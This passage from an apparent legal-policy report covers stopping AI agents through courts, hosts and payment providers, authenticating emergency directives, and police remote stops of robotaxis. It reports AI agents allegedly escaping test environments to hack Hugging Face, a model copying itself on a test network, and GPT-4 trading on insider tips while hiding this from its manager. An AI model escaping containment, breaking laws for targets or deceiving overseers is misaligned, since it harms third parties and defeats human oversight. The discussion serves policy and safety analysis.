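The deployer is usually the best place to start, because it can stop one session without affecting its other customers. If a model company cuts off the whole shopping service, thousands of people lose their agents because of one order for tickets. Hosts are getting more precise tools. Blycha and colleagues describe a platform that NVIDIA launched in September 2026, which isolates each agent and can quarantine one that tries to escape.

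The payment provider can be the most useful when nobody knows who runs the agent. In LCX's case, a restraining order froze the wallet's coins three days before the token arrived. The company maintaining the coins was in court for the hearing, so the judge could act before anyone had identified the thieves. But LCX was claiming those particular coins as stolen property. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts generally cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated assets just to secure a future award of damages. The ticket seller might therefore get an order to cancel the purchases, but not one to freeze the shopper's bank account.

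### Amazon v. Perplexity

A site doesn't need a court order to block an agent, but it may want one if the agent keeps coming back. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's shopping assistant.

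Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and its California equivalent, alleging that Perplexity had disguised its assistant as a human shopper. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising and upselling (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

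On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even when customers had allowed the assistant into their own accounts (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction during the appeal, according to Retail Insight Network. It cancelled the injunction on 4 August.

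The appeals court's reasoning depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The hacking law applies to "whoever" does so without authorisation, which means a person or an organisation. The judges wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person", and found that the customers were the ones using it, through their own computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users into criminals. They limited the ruling to the facts before them and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for torts. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision as replacing a bad precedent with a better one.

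Under the ruling, the user is legally responsible for the access, but Perplexity is best able to stop it. The assistant depends on instructions from both the user and Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity could probably keep it out of Amazon's store with one change. If Amazon can proceed only against customers, it would need a very large number of orders to keep the assistant out. The court noted that Amazon can set terms of service for its users, but suing its own customers would be bad for business.

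The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, raised a precedent closer to the forty tickets. In 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers snap up scarce seats. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster might have had to pursue the brokers instead. Goldman suggests that courts may now look more closely at how much a software provider does for its users, and treat a provider that does too much as the one acting. That would be sensible, but nobody yet knows how much a provider could do before courts treated it that way.

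Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do. The ruling was limited to the facts before the court, so a different account of what those servers do could change the result.

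Amazon acted much faster against another agent, Meta's new AI assistant Muse. After Meta refused its request to remove the store from Muse, Amazon began blocking the assistant on the evening of Sunday 20 September and showing its users a warning about unauthorised agents, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself, but evidently found another way to recognise it. A small ticket seller may not have the staff to do the same, and a block based on behaviour can also shut out real customers.

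### The Hugging Face incident

Stopping an agent's purchases can usually wait a day or two, but stopping its intrusion into someone else's computers is more urgent. OpenAI's agents or models were allegedly involved in a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

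If OpenAI was running the agents itself, it was the developer, deployer and principal, so there was no chain of companies to trace. It could have ended the test or cut the agents off from the model. Hugging Face could have blocked the agents' accounts and connections without knowing who was running them. Each step can take minutes once somebody notices the problem. A judge could hardly have acted sooner, so the speed of the response depended mainly on monitoring.

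Monitoring is also part of *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, a lawsuit that California filed on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about safety. California still has to prove this. It sued about four months after the incident, too late to stop it, but an order could require closer supervision of future tests. The lawsuit also avoids the problem in Amazon's case, because the complaint concerns OpenAI's own decisions about testing rather than what a customer did with a tool.

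### Standing channels in Europe

The EU requires many online companies to open a channel for contact in advance, whereas an American plaintiff often has to work out how to reach a company after something has gone wrong. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, every provider of an "intermediary service", such as a web host or social network, must publish an electronic contact point for the authorities. It must also give users a contact point that does not rely solely on automated tools such as chatbots. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a legal representative inside it, who can be liable if the provider does not comply.

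The Act also requires an order against illegal content to include its legal basis, the reasons for it, a way to locate the content and information on how to appeal. The company must report without undue delay whether and when it complied, a requirement missing from California's geofencing rule.

The EU's rules on terrorist content set a fixed deadline for carrying out an order, which the Digital Services Act does not. Since June 2022, a hosting company has had one hour from receiving a removal order to take the material down or block it throughout the EU. If the authority has never sent the company an order before, it must explain the procedure at least 12 hours in advance, except in an emergency. The deadline is suspended while compliance is technically impossible through no fault of the company, or while the company is waiting for a correction to an obviously mistaken order. A company that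 systematically fails to comply can be fined up to 4% of its global turnover.

These rules are a good model for orders about agents, although they fit imperfectly. A company that hosts someone else's agent probably provides an intermediary service, but a company that runs its own shopping agent may not. Both laws also mainly concern information. An authority can give the address of a web page that a host should remove, but an agent's next purchase has no address yet, so the order would have to identify a session or an account. Even a one-hour deadline is long for software, since an agent placing ten orders a minute would place 600 in that time.

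### Should the agent obey?

The agent itself could be the fastest to act on a court order. For example, an agent that buys tickets might read the order in its inbox at 3 a.m. and stop buying while the people responsible for it are asleep.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agents in high-stakes settings, especially in government, should refuse to break core laws even when their principals tell them to. An agent loyal only to its principal could carry out illegal orders that a human might refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. Today's models can read ordinary legal language, so engineers would not have to translate every statute into code. The proposal would place legal duties directly on agents without necessarily giving them rights. That would require new law, since the Ninth Circuit recently held that an existing statute applies to people and organisations,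 not their tools.

A statute against fraud is easier for an agent to follow than an order that arrives by email, because the statute is public and applies to everyone, while the order may be forged, meant for another agent or no longer in force. For example, Perplexity had to take the injunction against it seriously in March, but the injunction no longer existed by September. An agent that found a copy then and didn't check its status would have obeyed it by mistake.

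Agents may also not comply reliably. In a 2023 experiment by the safety research group Apollo Research, GPT-4 acted as a stock trader under pressure to make money. It used an illegal insider tip in about three-quarters of the runs, and usually hid this from its manager. GPT-4 is now very old. In December 2025, Miles Li and colleagues tested 12 newer models on tasks where breaking a legal, ethical or safety rule helped to meet a performance target. Depending on the model, they broke the rules in about 1% to more than 70% of cases. The range suggests that training makes a large difference, but neither experiment tested whether an agent would obey a court order addressed to its principal.

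As a compromise, the agent could pause only the activity that the order describes and alert a human to check the order. Suppose that pausing for an hour costs the user $50, while ignoring a genuine order for an hour causes $10,000 of harm. If one message in 100 is genuine, pausing is worthwhile because it prevents an average of $100 of harm per message and costs slightly less than $50. If attackers learn about the policy and send five times as many fakes, the benefit falls to about $20 per message, which is below the cost of pausing, so the agent should carry on. The policy would therefore work only with a quick way to reject forgeries. Even then, the deployer should remain responsible for compliance, or it could blame the agent for misreading the order.

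### Software nobody can stop

All these methods work only if somebody can still control the software. The thieves in LCX's case had passed the stolen coins through Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where money came from. Users deposit fixed amounts into a shared pool and withdraw them later, so an observer cannot easily match deposits to withdrawals. In 2020 the developers gave up the ability to change its main programs, which have kept running with nobody in charge.

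In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder billions of dollars. Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them. The sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block foreigners' property, but the court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own them, control them or stop others from using them. The court left it to Congress to fill any gap in the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

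Ooki DAO's token holders had keys that could suspend trading, so a judge had someone to order. Nobody had such keys to Tornado Cash, so it would have kept running whatever the Fifth Circuit decided. The authorities could still prosecute the people who built it. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but the conviction did not shut the programs down.

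Most AI agents are easier to stop than Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a network of thousands of computers whose owners earn fees for keeping it going, while an agent needs a computer powerful enough to run its model and somebody to pay for it. An agent would be harder to stop if it ran on an open-weight model, paid its own bills in cryptocurrency and copied itself to new machines, as a model did on Anthropic's easily breached test network. A court would then have to work through hosts and payment companies, and some of the machines might belong to people who did not know the agent was there.

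Lawmakers could act before an agent reaches that point by making it an offence to release one that can spend money or copy itself unless an identified person remains able to shut it down. The rule would not deter every criminal, but it would let prosecutors charge a developer who deliberately gives up that ability, without waiting for the agent to hurt someone.

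## Checking that a directive is genuine and lawful

Whoever can shut down an agent has to know whose orders to follow. A channel that lets a fire commander clear a street within minutes would work just as fast for an impostor, and a real police officer could use it for something the law doesn't allow. Checking the sender's identity can stop an impostor, but it doesn't establish whether a real officer's order is lawful.

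### Forged emergency requests

Technology companies have dealt for years with urgent demands from officials they cannot see. When someone's life is at risk, US police can send a company an emergency data request, which asks for a customer's details without a warrant or subpoena. Krebs on Security (2022), a news site about online crime, reported that criminals were forging these requests. The chat platform Discord confirmed that it had checked that one request came from a real police account and then handed over data, but a criminal had taken over the account.

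The privacy association IAPP summarised a Bloomberg report that Meta, Apple, Google and Twitter had also been deceived. Criminals used the data to break into accounts and extort women and minors.

In November 2024, the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* warned of growing interest in forged emergency data requests on criminal forums. It said criminals exploit urgency to cut short a company's checks. It advised companies to look for doctored signatures and for laws that the supposed sender would not cite, and to contact the sender and the originating authority if in doubt. PayPal had rejected one forged request about a supposed child-trafficking investigation, even though it included a case number.

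Kodex, which screens police requests for technology firms, handled 1,597 emergency requests in a year, and 485 of them (30%) failed a second check, according to Krebs on Security (2024). The 30% figure isn't a fraud rate, because a genuine request can fail and a good forgery can pass. The volume of requests also makes careful checking difficult. Verizon received more than 36,000 emergency requests in the second half of 2023, or nearly 200 a day.

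Despite the warnings, in 2025 the cable company Charter gave a man's name, home address and phone numbers to someone posing as a Florida police officer. TechSpot, retelling an investigation by Wired, reports that this took minutes, whereas an ordinary subpoena or warrant may take days to process. Amazon said it had blocked an impersonator after noticing irregularities. Nobody has published a comparison of error rates for urgent and ordinary requests, and criminals also forge subpoenas, but urgency probably weakens checking because urgent requests are handled so much faster.

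Impostors also target the public. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports nearly 61,000 complaints between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion. An agent that handles its user's email and money will receive some of these impostors' messages.

### Handling an urgent directive

A company could limit the risk from forgeries with the following procedure:

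1. The agency enrols before any emergency. Using contact details it has found independently, the company confirms who may send directives and what each person may order.
2. The official's software signs each directive digitally and adds the time and a unique number, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
3. The company's system checks the signature against the enrolled key, which takes less than a second.
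4. If a mistake could do serious harm, an employee calls the agency on the number recorded at enrolment, never on a number in the message.
5. The system logs who sent the directive, the legal basis they gave, and what the company did.
6. The directive expires at a set time unless the official renews it.

Enrolment can fail. Paganini (2025) reports in *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)* that in September 2025 Google found that criminals had created an account in its portal for police requests. Google shut the account down, and TechRadar's *Google confirms hackers created their own account in sensitive law enforcement portal* reports that nobody used it to reach user data. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies and no master list of the people entitled to make emergency requests. A robotaxi company has an easier job than Google, because it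 needs to enrol only the agencies where its cars operate.

Signatures would help most with court orders, which criminals have forged to authorise wiretaps and to remove unfavourable reviews from websites. A 2021 Senate bill, the Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act, proposed that courts sign orders for surveillance, domain seizures and the removal of online content. Criminals can also steal signing keys, so a call-back is still worthwhile for the most dangerous directives.

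Expiry limits how long a forged directive lasts, and logging helps investigators find the sender, though neither keeps the directive out. The right duration depends on the incident. SFMTA told the California DMV that some incidents restrict a road for days, while others allow traffic to return before the last crew has left. It therefore wanted emergency officials to set and extend the duration themselves, as they now can for geofencing messages.

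The California DMV requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet current industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks and "false vehicle control commands". This rule covers the vehicle's security, and the geofencing rules contain no matching duty to authenticate each message. If a caller posing as a fire captain persuades a remote operator to move a taxi, the car receives a genuine command, which protections against false commands are not designed to block.

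### When a message to an AI model claims authority

An online agent may receive a forged order without an employee seeing it first. How the agent responds depends partly on the rules its developer trained it to follow.

OpenAI ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, the developer or the user, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this ranking the chain of command. Under the *Model Spec* (2025), instructions inside a web page, a file or a tool's output have no authority by default, and the model should treat them as information. OpenAI reorganised these rules around five values in October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts more weight on good judgement in situations that the instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in practice, so the treatment of instructions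 from outside sources has probably changed little.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models makes a similar distinction. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, the business deploying it and the user, and treats instructions in emails, documents and tool results as information. Anthropic also wants Claude to be sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency. When it is unclear who sent an instruction, Claude should be more willing to accept a request to be careful than one to do something riskier.

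Neither company gives police officers or judges their own level of authority over agents, so a genuine court order in an agent's inbox has no more authority than a forged one. This default is sensible while agents cannot check a court's signature, but it means the order has to reach a human who can verify it.

### An order to halt a payment

Suppose a building firm's agent is due to pay a supplier $8,000 at 5 p.m. At 4:40 it receives an email, apparently from a detective, ordering it to halt the payment because the supplier is under investigation for fraud. Under either company's rules, the agent need not obey the email, but it should tell the firm about it. If the firm has allowed it to delay payments, it can hold this one and ask a manager to call the police department using a number found independently of the email.

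Say that paying late costs the firm $40, while paying a fraudster would cost it the full $8,000. If *p* is the chance that the order is genuine, holding the payment is worthwhile when:

*p* × 8,000 > (1 − *p*) × 40

This is true whenever *p* is above about 0.5%, so the agent can reasonably hold the payment on weak evidence.

The next morning the same sender tells the agent to transfer the $8,000 to an account that investigators supposedly control. Kodex founder Matt Donahue told Krebs on Security that a criminal can use a forged freeze order to build trust before asking for the money. If the transfer order is forged, obeying it costs $8,000. If it is genuine, waiting a day to verify it might cost $100. The agent would have to be almost 99% sure the order is genuine before obeying at once, and an unverified email can't justify that much confidence. Only a human who has confirmed the order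 should be able to approve the transfer.

The hold also needs an expiry time. If nobody has confirmed the order by the end of the next working day, the agent should ask the manager whether to pay. Otherwise anyone with the agent's address could block the firm's payments indefinitely.

### Genuine but unlawful

In July 2026 the US Justice Department withdrew subpoenas to New York Times journalists after a long court hearing. Judge Arun Subramanian had found many problems with the subpoenas, according to *subpoenas*, a collection of Techdirt posts by Masnick and Cushing. The government called the problems "inadvertent errors". The subpoenas would have passed any check on the sender's identity, because the Justice Department really had issued them. The journalists were protected because a subpoena leaves time for a judge to review it before anyone complies.

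An order to stop a car leaves no such time. Stopping a car is a seizure, and the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable seizures. In *Automated Seizures* (2019), Joh asked what law and policy should apply when police can stop cars remotely and automatically instead of chasing them. She noted that traffic stops are the most common contact most American adults have with the police, so a change in how stops work would affect many people.

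The passenger is probably seized if police order the taxi to stop in order to detain her. In *Brendlin v. California* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a traffic stop seizes the passengers as well as the driver, because a reasonable passenger would not feel free to leave. A remote command has the same effect even if no officer is in sight. The Court distinguished people whom the police delay only incidentally, such as drivers stuck in traffic behind a stop. A passenger whose taxi detours around a fire is probably in that position.

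Police suspicion must rest on specific facts that suggest a crime or a traffic violation. *When Autonomous Vehicles Take over the Road* (2021) argues that this requirement still applies to automated cars, although officers lose the clues they used to get from watching a driver. If an automated taxi swerves, it may have a software fault, and the swerving is not evidence that the passenger is drunk.

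The Supreme Court held in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that a real traffic violation justifies a stop even if the officer's motive is to investigate something else. *Deprogramming Bias* proposes that courts exclude evidence from such pretextual stops, with exceptions for major threats to public safety. Passengers in driverless taxis may already have some protection under *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), which allows a stop to last only as long as its purpose requires. Because there is no driver's licence to check, an officer who has left a notice of noncompliance should usually let the passenger go.

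In *Autonomous Vehicles and Police De-Escalation*, Woods expects automation to remove many reasons for stops, since states could abolish licence requirements and officers might no longer need to look for drunk drivers. But remote commands could lead to more stops, because each one would take almost no effort. An officer could halt every taxi in a district to look for one suspect. In *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected checkpoints meant for ordinary crime control, but suggested that police could set up a roadblock to catch a dangerous criminal fleeing along a particular route. A mass command to taxis would probably face a similar test.

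A 2015 Slashdot discussion, *When Should Cops Be Allowed To Take Control of Self-Driving Cars?*, asked whether a passenger should be able to override a police command to stop. Under present law, she generally has to submit to the stop and challenge it later, though she can refuse to consent to a search. In *Byrd v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a driver not named on a rental agreement could still object to a search of the car. *Property, Persons, and Institutionalized Police Interdiction in Byrd v. United States* (Miller, 2019) examines the case. A paying robotaxi passenger has a comparable argument, certainly for her bag. Her claim to the cabin is weaker, because the company owns the car and may consent to a search of it.

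The company can refuse an informal request to stop a car, but in California its remote operator must obey police commands once a traffic stop is under way. The state requires the company to have staff who can immobilise a car, but doesn't specify what an official must know or suspect before asking them to do so. By contrast, police and firefighters may use a built-in override only "as necessary to respond to an emergency". The state should apply the same limit to remote stops and leave ordinary traffic violations to officers who are present.

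### The Outer Richmond arrests

Shortly before 4 a.m. on 3 September 2026, San Francisco police arrested a boy and a girl riding in a Waymo in the Outer Richmond district. Waymo had alerted the emergency services to an "AR-style" ghost gun, a firearm without a serial number, and police carried out what they called a "high-risk vehicle stop" (Ruskin, 2026, *Pair of Juveniles Arrested After Waymo Reports 'AR-Style' Ghost Gun to SFPD*). Officers also found suspected marijuana and mace spray.

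Accounts differ on who stopped the car. The headline of Police1's *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders carrying ghost gun* (2026) suggests that the Waymo pulled over by itself, while *Waymo Alerts San Francisco Police to Armed Juveniles Riding in Driverless Vehicle* (2026) reports that officers stopped it. The difference matters in court:

| What happened | Likely legal effect |
|---|---|
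| Officers pulled the car over with lights and siren | An ordinary police stop, which seized both riders |
| Police asked Waymo to halt the car | A remote police stop, which needed the same suspicion |
| Waymo halted the car on its own initiative | No police seizure until officers took control, because the Fourth Amendment does not restrict private companies acting for themselves |

Police probably had enough suspicion in all three cases. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous call about a young man with a gun at a bus stop did not justify searching him. Waymo's report was much stronger evidence because police knew who made it and could hold the company responsible for a false alarm.

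A known source can still be mistaken. In the San Mateo case two months earlier, Waymo's representative had relied on the internal camera (Katsuyama, *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns*, 2026). What looked like a gun was a toy that shot water beads (ABC News, *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo*, 2026). The stop was probably still lawful, because reasonable suspicion can be wrong, but armed officers confronting a teenager with a toy gun can make a fatal mistake. Waymo could reduce that danger by sending the police a still image with its report, so they can judge the weapon themselves.

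### Comply first or check first?

Some harm happens before anyone can review the order. 404 Media's *Verizon Gave Her Data to a Stalker* describes how Verizon gave a woman's address and phone logs to a man posing as a police officer, who then drove to an address carrying a knife. Police arrested him, but the disclosure could not be undone. Checking first can do just as much harm when the request is genuine and the person at risk is missing or suicidal.

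The sensible order depends on which mistake would be easier to undo.

| Directive | If it is forged | If it is genuine and the company waits ten minutes | Sensible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep taxis off two streets | Some detours | A taxi may block a fire engine | Comply once the signature passes, then call back |
| Halt a payment | A late fee | The money may be gone | Pause, then check |
| Pull over an occupied taxi | The passenger may be stranded with an attacker | A suspect may escape | Call back first, unless waiting would endanger someone |
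| Disclose a passenger's address | The impostor can find her | Usually little, but a life may depend on it | Call back first, even in an emergency |

The last row is strict because a call to an enrolled agency should take only a few minutes.

Civil liberties groups are wary of fast channels in general. Restore the Fourth (2023), which campaigns against government surveillance, warns that connected vehicles carry all the usual risks of communications technology, including hacking. Security expert Bruce Schneier has long argued that criminals will use any method built to let police bypass encryption. In *Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests*, he describes forged emergency data requests as a non-technical version of the same problem. Genuine officials are also a concern. A RAND report quoted on Slashdot warned of abuses if access to vehicle controls and passenger information was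 not tightly restricted.

One traditional protection is to notify the person affected. Trujillo (2026), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cites Google's promise to email users before it gives their data to a government agency. Advance notice gives users time to object, but it can't help a passenger whose driverless taxi is already pulling over. Within a day, she could instead receive a record of who ordered the stop and why, unless a judge agreed to delay it. Without that record, she might never know whether a police officer, an impostor or a software fault had stopped the taxi.

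Emergency crews worry that a stopped car will move, because they may be standing in front of it. SFMTA argued that the DMV increased the danger to responders by dropping a proposed requirement for an indicator on the outside of each vehicle showing whether it would remain stopped. A firefighter in front of a car needs it to stay still at once, and an impostor gains little from immobilising an empty taxi for a few minutes. The company should therefore comply immediately and use the car's cameras to check who is there.

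The two sides' demands conflict less if the company does most of its checking when an agency enrols, because it can then answer that agency's dispatchers in seconds. Wildfires are harder to handle because they can bring in crews from distant counties whose agencies the company has never dealt with. The company could accept a small avoidance zone from these crews for 15 minutes while it calls the local dispatch centre, and refuse any order to move an occupied car until the centre confirms who they are.
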